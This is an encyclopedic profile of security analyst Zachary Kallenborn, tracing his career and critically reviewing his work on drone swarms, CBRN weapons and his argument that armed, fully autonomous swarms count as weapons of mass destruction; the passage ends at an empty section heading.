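# Zachary Kallenborn: career and work on drones, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction

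## Education, employment and fellowships

Zachary (Zak) Kallenborn is an American security analyst who writes about drones, autonomous weapons, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Other writers cite him mainly for his claim that some drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and change their behaviour in response, without a person steering each one. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn (2020) argued that a swarm belongs in that category if it is armed and both moves and picks its targets without human control. He has published more than 50 articles, according to *Zachary Kallenborn*, his page at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The New York Times, NPR and the BBC have covered his research, and he appeared in the 2023 Netflix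 documentary *Unknown: Killer Robots*.

The definition of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is contested, but it usually includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and often radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. The term CBRN weapons covers all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, regardless of how many people a given weapon would kill. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack.

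"WMD" is the least precise of these terms. Seth Carus, whose work Kallenborn draws on, counted 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some list CBRN weapons, while others cover anything that kills or disrupts on a large scale, possibly including cyberattacks. Carus favours a United Nations definition from the 1940s, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Kallenborn treats armed, fully autonomous swarms as one kind of LAWS, so his conclusion implies that any LAWS that can cause mass casualties, not only drones, could qualify as WMD.

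### From mathematics to nonproliferation

Kallenborn started out in mathematics and had published in the field before he left high school, according to *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists*, a 2023 profile by George Mason University. But he wanted "something that would be directly useful for people's day-to-day lives". He did not think of national security as a subject he could study, because he associated it with Jack Bauer, the agent in the television series *24*. Then, in his first year at the University of Puget Sound in Washington state, he heard a talk on cybersecurity and promptly added a second major in international relations.

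Sources differ on that second major. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with US security clearances, interviewed him in 2021 and also listed it as international relations. *Zak Kallenborn ’13*, a University of Puget Sound alumni profile, lists it as government and politics, and the university is more likely to have the formal name right. He graduated in 2013 with minors in German, history and physics.

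An internship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, led Kallenborn to study weapons. He worked on chemical and biological warfare there and, according to George Mason's profile, developed a fascination with cataclysmic terrorism. The center is part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in the same city, which lists him among its 2015 graduates with a master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. (Nonproliferation is the effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.) Philipp Bleek, an associate professor at the institute, later co-wrote work on drone swarms with him.

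Kallenborn became interested in drones later, by coincidence, when he found out that drone swarms were not science fiction. He was already trained in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why he asked whether swarms should be classed with them.

Kallenborn told ClearanceJobs that national security is arguably the most interdisciplinary career. Someone who works on terrorism can study its psychology, the science of the weapons, the policies against it, or the religious and ideological motives behind it. On Twitter, he called himself an "analyst in horrible ways people kill each other".

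### Consulting work

Kallenborn worked mainly as a security consultant for about eight years, according to KCIS's *Zachary Kallenborn*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference. It describes research, analysis and writing for US agencies and other governments. ClearanceJobs put his experience at roughly five years in 2021, and Defence IQ's *Zak Kallenborn*, an undated speaker biography that must be a few months older, put it at four and a half. All three figures suggest that he started in about 2016, the year after his master's degree.

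His clients included offices in the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. For them he assessed risks, studied military doctrine (the principles by which armed forces plan to fight), reviewed research literature and gathered information from public sources. He also did "futures analysis", working out how a threat might develop before there is much record of it. He takes the same approach in his published work, much of which concerns weapons and attacks that nobody has yet seen on any scale.

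By May 2020 he was a senior consultant at ABS Group, a risk consultancy. His study for the Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies lists that job title and includes a note that the views are his own, not those of any employer or funder. The Air Force adds a disclaimer that the paper does not reflect official policy, so citing it as an Air Force finding overstates its standing.

It is less clear how long he stayed at ABS Group. KrimDok's *Kallenborn, Zachary*, an entry in a German criminology catalogue, still lists the post in August 2022, though cataloguers often copy from older biographies. In 2021 he was also researching drones with the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. He studied how the growth of drone swarms affects national security and how to reduce the dangers, including swarms' inability to tell soldiers from civilians. By 2024 he had become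 lead researcher at Looking Glass USA, which the author note in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Terrorists on the Rampage* describes as a counter-drone consultancy and investment firm. That post gave him a commercial connection to the field he was writing about, which is relevant when reading his work on drone defences from that period.

### Fellowships and affiliations

Most articles introduce Kallenborn by his fellowships. He held several at once, along with a senior consulting post, so they can hardly all have been full-time jobs, although the University of Puget Sound counts two of them among his "day jobs". Fellowships of this kind usually give an outside researcher an affiliation with an institution and colleagues to write with.

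Kallenborn's research, university and Army positions also seem to have come after the writing on drone swarms that made his name. IDGA's *Zachary Kallenborn*, an early speaker biography, and the note in the Air Force study of May 2020 mention only his consulting work at ABS Group. By the time of his ClearanceJobs interview in 2021, he had a research affiliation, a university fellowship and an Army title. Short biographies leave things out, so he may have held some of these positions earlier.

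Kallenborn was a research affiliate of the Unconventional Weapons and Technology Division at START, the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism, a research centre at the University of Maryland. START uses the title in *It's a bird, it's a plan, it's...time to plan for drones*, a notice of one of his articles. Gary Ackerman, who later wrote with him on terrorism, directed the division from September 2014 to December 2017, according to the CV published by the University at Albany (2023). Ackerman left the post some years before the first dated mention of Kallenborn as an affiliate.

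Kallenborn is a policy fellow at George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government in Virginia. His degrees are from Puget Sound and Middlebury. George Mason presents him to the public as one of its experts. After a driver killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, the university described his research on such attacks in *Chaos on Bourbon Street* (2025).

CSIS lists Kallenborn as a non-resident adjunct fellow. In April 2023 it published a commentary on supplying unmanned ground vehicles to Ukraine, which he wrote with Marcel Plichta, a doctoral candidate in international relations and a frequent co-author. Kallenborn is also a fellow of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, a think tank. He sits on the advisory boards of Synthetic Decision Group, a company, and the University of Akron's Michael J. Morell Center for Intelligence and Security Studies.

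Biographies of Kallenborn disagree on whether he is still affiliated with START. His 2024 KCIS biography says he was affiliated "until recently", and Lawfare's biography, *Zachary Kallenborn*, lists the affiliation as former. CSIS still lists it as current, as did the author note in *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, July 2024), an article on how attackers defeat drone defences. Journals often collect author notes months before publication, and think tanks can leave fellows' pages unchanged for years. Most likely, the affiliation ended in 2024 and CSIS has not updated its page.

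### The Army's "Mad Scientists"

Kallenborn holds the title "Officially proclaimed U.S. Army Mad Scientist", which comes from the Mad Scientist initiative of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The command trains soldiers and writes the Army's doctrine. The U.S. Army (2018) describes the initiative as a "community of action" that brings together universities, industry and government to explore future warfare.

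The Army's Mad Scientist initiative first ran from 2000 to 2010 and lapsed while the Army was busy in Afghanistan and Iraq, its staff told GovCIO Media for *Who Are the Army’s Mad Scientists?*. The Army relaunched it in 2015. In early 2018, its core team of five civil servants and contractors was studying what fighting might look like between 2030 and 2050. Its director, Lee Grubbs, believed that most of the relevant knowledge lay outside the Defense Department, so the team sought it through conferences at universities, monthly online talks, published calls for ideas, and a blog that took guest posts. A typical conference had about 125 invited guests and about 500 online viewers.

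The Army credits the 2017 conferences with helping to develop its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and its concept of "multi-domain battle", which combines operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The programme's staff told GovCIO Media that anyone could take part, including people with no Defense Department connection. Kallenborn's title identifies him as one of the programme's outside experts, but it is not a rank and does not mean that the Army has endorsed his views on swarms.

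His best-documented part in the Mad Scientist programme is an online panel on the future of unmanned aircraft, held on 16 September 2020. The U.S. Army report on the panel, which misspells his name as "Kellenborn", describes him only as a senior consultant at ABS Group, so the Mad Scientist title may have come later, though it was in use by 2021. The other speakers were Sam Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, who spoke on Russian drones, and David Goldstein, who led a counter-drone team at the Army's Armaments Center. All three said swarms were the most serious concern.

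In a passage quoted in the report, Kallenborn wrote that because drone swarms could be cheap and spread widely, the United States should consider giving counter-drone equipment to units as small as the fire team, which in the US Army is about four soldiers. Commanders would have to weigh the drone threat against other threats, he wrote, and the new equipment against whatever it replaced. Four soldiers on foot can carry only so much, and he does not settle in the quoted passage whether the exchange is worth making.

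He also cited the 2019 attack on a Saudi oil facility, which he said had cut global oil production by five percent. The example supports the point that drones can do strategic damage at low cost, but it is weaker evidence about swarms. By his definition, drones form a swarm only if they communicate and adjust to one another, and a group that follows programmed routes can set fire to a refinery as well as a swarm can.

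### King's College London and Oxford

Kallenborn moved from consulting towards academic research in about 2024. His Irregular Warfare Initiative author note from that year places him at Looking Glass USA and does not mention a doctorate. His KCIS biography, from the same year, describes his consulting as past work and lists him as an MPhil/PhD student in War Studies at King's College London. British universities often register doctoral students for the MPhil, a lower degree, and move them up to the PhD after a review. His research at King's concerns risk and uncertainty, on topics including global catastrophes, critical infrastructure and drone warfare.

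His link with Oxford appeared in 2025. *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by Kallenborn and Willis in the journal *Risk Analysis*, lists four affiliations for him: King's, CSIS, the Schar School, and the University of Oxford's "Emerging Threats Group", whose full name is the Emerging Threats & Technology Working Group. The group meets each term, in Oxford and online, to discuss what technologies such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing and directed energy mean for national security, according to the University of Oxford's *Emerging Threats and Technology Group*. It also produces a journal, and Small Wars Journal's *Oxford University's Emerging Threats Group Journal* (2025) announced the first volume that March. Some of his biographies say only that he is "affiliated with Oxford University", which could suggest a post or a course of study, either of which would be a closer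 connection than membership of a working group.

Exact start dates are scarce, so the years for most of his posts rest on dated biographies and author notes.

| Post | Earliest dated evidence | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security consultant | About 2016, counting back from 2021 | 2024, when he described it as past |
| Senior consultant, ABS Group | May 2020 | August 2022 |
| Research affiliate, START | 2021 | July 2024; since ended |
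| Policy fellow, Schar School | 2021 | Late 2025 |
| Army "Mad Scientist" | 2021 | August 2025 |
| Lead researcher, Looking Glass USA | 2024 | 2024 |
| Adjunct fellow, CSIS | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Fellow, National Institute for Deterrence Studies | 2024 | August 2025 |
| MPhil/PhD student, King's College London | 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Emerging Threats Group, Oxford | 2025 | Late 2025 |

The most recent dated biography accompanies Kallenborn (2025), *Stop Saying “Uncrewed” Vehicles*, an article published on 15 August 2025 by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Armed forces have begun to replace "unmanned" with "uncrewed", but Kallenborn prefers "drones" because the vehicles do have crews, who sit somewhere else. A team flying a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine has three or four members, and a 2012 count found at least 171 people behind a single patrol by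 Reapers, the Air Force's large armed drones. He argues that planners who forget these people will misjudge what drones cost and overlook the crews as targets.

That biography described him as still a student at King's, with ties to Oxford, CSIS, George Mason and the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. *Risk Analysis* accepted his infrastructure paper two months later, on 20 October 2025. There is no record of a completed doctorate as of December 2026. That would be normal for someone who enrolled in about 2024, since a full-time British PhD usually takes three to four years. The evidence for his fellowships stops in late 2025, so it is uncertain whether he still holds each of them.

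## Drone swarms and CBRN weapons: the work with Philipp Bleek

Kallenborn had learned by chance that drone swarms were real, and by August 2017 he was publishing on them. He was then a senior associate analyst at the research organisation ANSER. His article *Swarming Sea Mines*, written for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), proposed minefields of undersea drones that could move and coordinate their attacks.

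The US Navy's Strategic Studies Group had concluded that the next capital ship, the type around which a navy builds its fleet, would be a network of people and machines. Kallenborn suggested that swarms of mines and their support ships could form that network. Mines had seriously damaged or sunk 15 US ships since the Second World War, nearly four times as many as all other threats combined. However, a fleet can avoid an ordinary minefield after finding it. In his proposal, sensor drones would spread out to look for ships and alert attack drones, which would converge on an enemy from several directions or let a friendly vessel pass. After a set time, the mines could disarm themselves and leave for the navy to collect and reuse.

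Kallenborn imagined tens of thousands of connected mines and thought that the main limit on their number was the information they would have to exchange. Exchanging it is harder under water, where radio works badly and the mines would have to signal by sound, which is slow, carries little data and produces many errors. Relays on the surface would help, but an enemy could spot and sink them. He considered these problems solvable and pointed to early experiments with underwater robots.

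Kallenborn's next article, *The Era of the Drone Swarm Is Coming*, covered swarms on land, at sea and in the air. The Modern War Institute published it on 25 October 2018, when he was an analyst at the Cadmus Group, working on doctrine for the US emergency management agency, FEMA. He was also a freelance researcher at the National Defense University, studying emerging technology and CBRN terrorism. He argued that a swarm's usefulness would depend on its size, its mix of drones, how easily commanders could add or remove drones, and its resistance to jamming. Losing a dozen drones would badly weaken a swarm of 20 but hardly affect one of 1,000. He suggested that swarms might cope with jamming by communicating indirectly, as ants do by leaving scent trails.

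### What counts as a drone swarm

Kallenborn's full definition of a drone swarm requires the drones to share an objective and to be "autonomously altering their behavior based on communication with one another". The drones need not be identical or close together, and a single swarm could include aircraft and submarines.

Kallenborn separates swarms from "drones en masse", which do not communicate with each other. People direct these drones live or program their routes in advance. He gave three reasons for the distinction in his 2020 Air Force study. People can keep track of only so many drones, which limits a mass more than a swarm. Jamming the links between drones disrupts only a swarm, since a mass has no such links. And anyone can launch a batch of shop-bought drones, but making them cooperate is a serious technical problem, especially for terrorists.

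Swarming is also an old military tactic, in which a force strikes one point from all directions. Mongol horse archers used it in the 12th and 13th centuries. A drone swarm can attack this way, but it is still a swarm when it only searches the ocean for a submarine.

Intel (2018) announced a record flight of 1,218 drones, which formed moving pictures in the sky, for the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The drones looked like a swarm but were not one. Each took its instructions from a central computer and did not communicate with the others, according to Peterson (2018), in *PyeongChang*. Kallenborn had correctly made the same point in his earlier Modern War Institute article, writing that Intel's drones appeared to rely on programmed behaviour. Yet in the 2020 study he used the Olympic show to illustrate the complex behaviour of swarms, two pages before he explained why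 preprogrammed drones do not qualify.

He may have made a similar mistake about China. In 2017 he wrote that China had reportedly fielded a swarm of 1,000 drones, but the news item he cited had a headline about breaking an Intel record, so the swarm was probably another light show.

Specialists disagree about whether anyone has built a true swarm. In *Drone swarms*, Verbruggen (2021) wrote that even the US military's test of more than 100 small Perdix drones, one of Kallenborn's regular examples, fell short of a fully developed swarm. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, Kallenborn (2024) wrote that several states had begun to integrate armed drones into collaborative swarms. In *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025) said they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. Bates runs a company that sells software for coordinating such systems, so she has a commercial interest in the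 claim that current products fall short.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Bates and Quick require a swarm to make decisions jointly, without a central controller or a designated lead drone. Kallenborn requires only that communication changes the drones' behaviour, and he has never specified how much communication is enough. Replying to a reader of his 2018 article, he wrote that a brief collision warning seemed too little and constant contact too much to require, and that he did not know where the threshold was.

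### Philipp Bleek

Philipp Bleek was senior adviser in 2012–13 to the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Philipp Bleek*. He also supported a Pentagon group that coordinated US agencies' work on Syria's chemical weapons. He taught at Middlebury, where he was also a fellow of the James Martin Center.

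Bleek probably taught Kallenborn, but the published accounts don't confirm it. In *Associate Professor Philipp C. Bleek and Zachary Kallenborn MANPTS '15 Publish*, a Middlebury news item, Leong describes Kallenborn as an alumnus of the programme in which Bleek teaches, but not as Bleek's student. Before either wrote about drones, the two gave a joint lecture on radical environmentalists and CBRN weapons, which START hosted in September 2016.

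Kallenborn and Bleek's main work on drones is "Swarming Destruction", an article in the *Nonproliferation Review* with Kallenborn as lead author. The issue is dated 2018, but the article went online in January 2019 and has a 2019 copyright line (Nonproliferation Review 2019). They condensed the argument for a wider audience in "Drones of Mass Destruction", published in *War on the Rocks*. Despite that title, they asked how swarms would affect CBRN weapons, not whether swarms are themselves WMD.

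### Nuclear attack and defence

Kallenborn and Bleek expected swarms to help both sides of a nuclear conflict. An attacker could use them to find air defences or to draw fire away from the aircraft and missiles carrying warheads. Missiles that shared information in flight could also change course when others failed. A defender could put swarms in the path of missiles and bombers, or send them to hunt for submarines.

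Kallenborn and Bleek were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more, but thought the defensive gains would matter more. Nuclear weapons already do so much damage that better delivery adds little. North Korea, for example, can deter the United States with a small, simple arsenal. A reliable way of stopping nuclear weapons would change much more, because a country that doubts its weapons will get through may build more or act more aggressively in a crisis. Russia objects to American missile defences for this reason.

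Defensive uses of swarms are therefore not necessarily safer. Submarines carry nuclear weapons partly because they are hard to find, which lets a country retaliate after a surprise attack. A swarm that could track them would help a country protect its cities, but it would also help that country strike first. In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson warns that nuclear powers may feel they must use their weapons or lose them.

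### Could a dome of drones stop a missile?

Their boldest defensive example is a dome of 100,000 cheap drones over an important target. They wrote that any incoming missile, "no matter how fast or maneuverable", would probably hit one, but left open whether a light drone could damage a warhead or knock it off course. They gave no calculation. The calculation below is not theirs and rests on rough assumptions.

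A hemisphere with a radius of 1 km has a surface of about 6.28 million square metres (2πr²). If the drones are evenly spaced, each has about 63 square metres to cover, a patch roughly 8 m across. Suppose a drone is 0.3 m wide, about the size of Intel's, and a warhead is 0.5 m wide. They collide only if their centres pass within 0.4 m of each other, so each drone blocks about 0.5 square metres (π × 0.4²), or 0.8% of its patch. A single layer of stationary drones would therefore stop fewer than one warhead in 100.

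To close the gaps, the same 100,000 drones would have to form a dome with a radius of about 90 m, enough to cover a stadium. Alternatively, more layers could be added, but with the drones placed at random, a 50% chance of a collision would take about 86 layers, or 8.6 million drones.

Drones that moved into the warhead's path would do far better. A drone might have to move up to about 5 m to cover its patch, which would take around a second from a standing start if it accelerated at 10 metres per second squared. A warhead travelling at 3 km per second would cover 3 km in that time, so the defenders would have to predict its path to within less than half a metre from that distance and signal the right drone at once. This might be possible for a warhead on a predictable course, but it would be much harder for a missile that can turn, the kind Kallenborn and Bleek hoped the dome would stop.

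A collision at that speed with one of Intel's eight-ounce drones would release about a megajoule, roughly the energy of a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. But a nuclear warhead could destroy what was under the dome without passing through it. The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 600 m above the city, and an attacker could set a larger warhead to explode just above a 1 km dome.

The idea works better against bombers, which Kallenborn and Bleek also discussed. An aircraft with a 50 m wingspan and wings a metre thick would sweep through about 65 square metres of the dome, so it would hit one drone on average, even if the drones stayed still.

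Power is another problem. Intel's drones could fly for up to 20 minutes, so keeping 100,000 of them in the air would take 300,000 launches an hour. Kallenborn told a reader in 2018 that recharging would be easier for defensive swarms, which would usually operate near friendly territory. Defenders could also wait for a warning before launching, if they could get that many drones up in time.

### Chemical and biological weapons

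Kallenborn and Bleek concluded that swarms would favour the attacker in the use of chemical and biological weapons. These weapons are often unreliable because weather and terrain affect them and protective equipment can reduce or prevent their effects. They argued that swarms that gathered information and adapted to it could make attacks more reliable and selective, and that armed forces could combine these weapons more closely with conventional ones. They expected this to encourage states to acquire chemical and biological weapons and to interest the more sophisticated terrorist groups.

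They also feared that drone swarms could weaken the norms against using chemical and biological weapons. Armies have neglected these weapons partly because they work poorly, and people condemn them partly because they harm bystanders. In 1968, nerve agent drifted from a US Army test site in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. The public reaction helped bring about the review that led President Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme. If swarms made the weapons more accurate, both reasons for restraint would weaken.

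Kallenborn and Bleek noted that international law, public opinion and political leaders might hold states back, and they did not claim that the norms would collapse. The legal barrier is stronger than their emphasis on accuracy implies, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical attacks on soldiers as well as civilians. A more precise chemical weapon would be just as illegal.

Defenders could use swarms to search for hidden weapons facilities, detect an attack, map the contaminated area and help clean it up. Kallenborn and Bleek rated these uses less significant than the offensive ones, because attacks are rare and it was uncertain whether anyone could build reliable detectors for small drones to carry.

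Bleek was later more cautious in assessing the terrorist threat. In a talk that drew on the joint articles, he said that for the foreseeable future drones were more likely to strengthen governments' responses to CBRN terrorism than to magnify the threat, according to the Middlebury Institute. In *Drones and CBRN Terrorism Threats and Responses*, Bleek (2020) called "drone-pocalypse" scenarios overblown. He argued that drones further complicate an already complicated attack, reducing the already small number of people able to carry one out. His argument makes the terrorist threat look smaller, but it does not contradict the 2019 articles outright, since they dealt with states as well as terrorists.

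### Objections and advice to government

Kallenborn and Bleek acknowledged that enemies could jam the signals linking a swarm's drones, or hijack the swarm by hacking it or feeding it false information. Analysts T.X. Hammes and Shmuel Shmuel disagreed about cost. Hammes expected small, smart drones to be cheap and get cheaper, while Shmuel thought that turning them into a working military system would cost more than most people assumed. Kallenborn and Bleek replied that whether a swarm is worth its cost depends on the job. A swarm costing millions of dollars could be worth buying if it protected an aircraft carrier.

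They had separate advice for each part of the US government:

- The Commerce Department should restrict exports of drones that can swarm and of related technology, especially anything that could improve the delivery of chemical or biological weapons.
- The Defense Department should include CBRN uses in its swarm research and study how adversaries might exploit them.
- The Department of Homeland Security should pay for research on detectors and decontamination equipment small enough for drones, and on swarms that could carry them.
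- The State Department should check whether existing treaties are adequate. In particular, it should consider how to cover swarms under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states that already restricts individual drones.
- Intelligence agencies should track foreign interest in swarms, above all in China.

They made a similar appeal to specialists in "Fellowship of the Drone", an article for the trade magazine *CBRNe World*. According to Leong, they called for government action to reduce the risks and develop the defensive uses.

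The export controls look hardest to enforce. A group of drones becomes a swarm largely through software, which is easier to copy and move than a missile. Kallenborn noted in 2020 that engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built some of the first swarms. Controls might still slow the spread of larger military drones, whose engines and airframes are harder to obtain.

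## The 2020 Air Force study: when a drone swarm counts as a WMD

After working with Bleek on CBRN weapons, Kallenborn wrote a study alone on whether a drone swarm could itself be a WMD. The Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, part of Air University in Alabama, published it on 6 May 2020. It is number 60 in a series that had earlier covered subjects such as the anthrax vaccine.

Kallenborn started from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film released by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the film, tiny drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with small explosive charges. It had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Its creator, the AI researcher Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that autonomous weapons automatically become WMD because "you can launch as many as you want".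 Kallenborn set out to test that claim, and he thanked both Russell and Bleek for their feedback.

Kallenborn concluded that Russell was right about one kind of swarm, which he named the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, or AFADS. "Fully autonomous" means the swarm moves and chooses its targets by itself. He saw no moral difference between a swarm whose targets are chosen by people and any other long-range weapon.

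### Why people set WMD apart

Kallenborn sorted the existing definitions of WMD into two classes and rejected both. The first class lists weapon types without a reason for including them, so it cannot be used to decide whether something new belongs on the list. The second defines WMD by their effects, which would include the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and perhaps even a chemical plant full of lethal gas.

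He also rejected the United Nations definition that Carus favours, under which a weapon can qualify if its destructive effect is comparable to that of existing WMD. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, a toxin. Kallenborn argued that every handgun would be a WMD if a weapon only had to match that effect.

So he asked instead why people treat WMD differently from other weapons. He found three reasons: the amount of harm they do, their inability to spare civilians, and their unusual ways of injuring people, such as disease or radiation.

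He thought swarms met the harm criterion because they can grow. A swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass virtually any threshold for mass casualties, and the main limit on size is the software needed to coordinate the drones. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, he pointed out that Intel had gone from flying 100 drones at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But Intel's light shows were not true swarms, in which the drones cooperate, so they are evidence only that flying many drones is easy.

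Kallenborn thought AFADS were the only drone swarms that resembled WMD in how hard it would be to spare civilians. Wind can carry nerve gas or anthrax into a town, and a nuclear blast is too large to confine to soldiers. An AFADS would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake through rain and smoke, then work out whether the person holding the rifle was a soldier or a farmer. It might also have to spare a soldier who was sick or wounded.

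No swarm qualified as a WMD based on how it injures people, because its bombs and bullets work like any others. If a swarm carries a chemical or biological agent, the WMD is the agent rather than the swarm.

AFADS therefore share two of the three features, but Kallenborn never explained why two are enough. He could have cited radiological weapons, which many definitions of WMD include even though, by his own account, they do not easily cause mass casualties. A weapon can evidently lack one feature and still count as a WMD.

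### Problems with the argument from scale

Any weapon does more harm in larger numbers. Ten thousand artillery shells would also pass any threshold for mass casualties, but nobody calls a shell a WMD. Kallenborn replies briefly in his Modern War Institute article that few limits apply to swarms, while "a number of factors", which he does not name, limit conventional weapons.

Russell's remark suggests a better reply. Ten thousand autonomous drones need hardly anyone to operate them, whereas every rifle needs a person to fire it, which would explain why numbers matter more for swarms than for rifles. But on this reasoning the danger comes from autonomy, so a swarm that needs people to approve each attack should not qualify as a WMD on harm either, though Kallenborn let all armed swarms qualify.

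Kallenborn's (2020) rule of thumb for a mass-destruction swarm, given in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, was 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. An M67 holds about 184 grams, so the whole swarm would carry about 184 kg of explosive, slightly less than an ordinary 1,000-pound bomb contains. The swarm could kill many more people than the bomb only because each drone could target a different person. Kallenborn admitted that the number was arbitrary and called for modelling to improve on it.

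Kallenborn was also inconsistent about small weapons. He used a single ricin pellet to dismiss the United Nations definition, but considered it irrelevant that a swarm might have only one armed drone, arguing that almost any WMD can be reduced to a trivial size.

Landmines are an awkward case for his argument. Armies have laid millions of them, they go off without a human decision, and they cannot tell a soldier from a child. They seem to have the same two features as AFADS, but few people call them WMD. His best defence is that mines stay where they are, while an AFADS can leave the battlefield, much as gas can drift off it. He made a similar point about gun turrets that pick their own targets. One on the Antarctic sea ice is no great danger, but if it had wheels it could roll into a research station.

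### Could machines learn to spare civilians?

The case against AFADS on civilian harm depends on how well machines can recognise targets, which changes over time. Kallenborn cited two roboticists with different views. Noel Sharkey expected in 2012 that the next 50 years might bring "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances. Ronald Arkin thought robots might eventually outperform soldiers. A robot can risk holding its fire because it is expendable, and it might have better sensors, combine information faster, feel no anger or fear, and be less prone to confirmation bias. It could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

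Kallenborn was only partly persuaded. He wrote that freedom from emotion and bias helps only if a robot's judgement is otherwise close to a person's, and that armies would not risk expensive robots as freely as Arkin assumed. He accepted that better technology might solve the problem, but based his argument on both sides' agreement that it would not do so soon.

Sharkey's forecast now looks too cautious, as he made it just as deep learning was beginning to transform machine vision. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attack drones used in Libya in 2020 could probably pick out moving objects and might have been able to tell people from cars and buildings. That is still far from being able to tell combatants from civilians.

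Combat has not settled the matter either. Much of the autonomy used in Ukraine by 2025 was narrow. A pilot chose the target, and software steered the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. A swarm of such drones would not be an AFADS. In November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

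If one drone in a swarm mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military transport and passes the error on, the others may attack too. Kallenborn raised this risk again in 2024, using the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for a tank. He added that drones could collectively draw a wrong conclusion from accurate information. Testing a single drone would not reveal either problem.

His wording was not always consistent with his reasoning. The study limits the claim to "the near term" or "the foreseeable future", while the Modern War Institute version calls AFADS "inherently" unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The limited claim is easier to defend, but it has the odd implication that a software update could stop a weapon from being a WMD without any change to its explosives.

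### Why states might build one, and what for

Kallenborn thought that states had good reasons both to build AFADS and to avoid them. People cannot follow the sensors and weapons of thousands of drones, and assigning an operator to each attack drone would cancel the savings. About a third of the Air Force drone crew members in focus groups for a 2017 RAND study already showed signs of burnout. Operators are also a weak point because an enemy can kill them, and waiting for their orders takes time. A state could store a fully autonomous swarm around a city until an attack came.

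But a coding error could turn a swarm against its own side, or send it into a neutral country and widen the war. Hackers might introduce errors that nobody could trace in such complex software. Voters and foreign governments might object, and air forces built around pilots might resist. Kallenborn concluded only that the emergence of AFADS was "plausible".

He then judged how well swarms would fill the roles that states and terrorists have given WMD. He considered the harm swarms can do, the defences against them, their stealth and how long they can stay in place.

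| Role | Kallenborn's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causing mass casualties | Highly effective against soft targets | Crowds and infantry have little protection |
| Deterring an enemy state | Possible, but weaker than nuclear weapons | Defences make the threat less reliable |
| Assassination | Poor for most states | A large swarm is easy to see and hear |
| Keeping an enemy out of an area | Depends on the situation | Batteries run down, and charging stations are targets |

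The Drone Center at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market, far more options than exist against nuclear weapons, but not all of them work well. In a model of an attack on an American destroyer, eight drones were enough to overwhelm the ship's defences and typically scored four hits, though jamming could reduce that number. Kallenborn also suggested that a genocidal government might want swarms that select victims by visible ethnic features. Such a government would tolerate errors that would deter most armies.

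### Treaties and the "swarm score"

Kallenborn argued that classifying AFADS as WMD would have legal effects. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where states may put WMD but do not define the term. He wanted the United States and other governments to state publicly that such treaties cover AFADS, and to debate whether using AFADS could justify military intervention. He also wanted them to extend UN Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep WMD from terrorists, to ready-made AFADS and the software behind them.

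A seabed ban could make the swarming sea mines Kallenborn proposed in 2017 illegal if they chose their own targets and rested on the ocean floor. The study cites that proposal when discussing the treaty. He also wrote that warships are comparatively easy to tell from civilian ships, with few obstructions in the way. His moral argument is therefore weakest where the two treaties would apply, because few civilians are there.

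An analyst can show that AFADS resemble WMD, but the legal status of such swarms depends on governments, which decide what their treaties cover. A statement by some governments would not bind the others.

To decide when a swarm counts as a WMD, Kallenborn suggested a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. He compared it to the firepower scores in war games, which combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire, but gave no formula. Multiplying the number of drones by the amount of explosive each carries would not work, because two large drones with a 1,000-pound bomb each would score about twice as high as his 1,000 drones with grenades. A useful score would have to reflect how many separate targets a swarm can find and hit.

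A score would also not show whether a swarm is autonomous, because autonomy exists mainly in code. Kallenborn proposed examining drones that had been shot down and finding the swarm size at which human control becomes virtually impossible. The size test could identify autonomy in very large swarms, but a small swarm might switch between manual and autonomous modes without any outward sign.

His other proposals included stronger rules against autonomous weapons and software that checks whether a target is civilian. But he thought the software could make autonomous weapons seem more ethical, which might lead more states to build them.

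### Should the term "WMD" survive?

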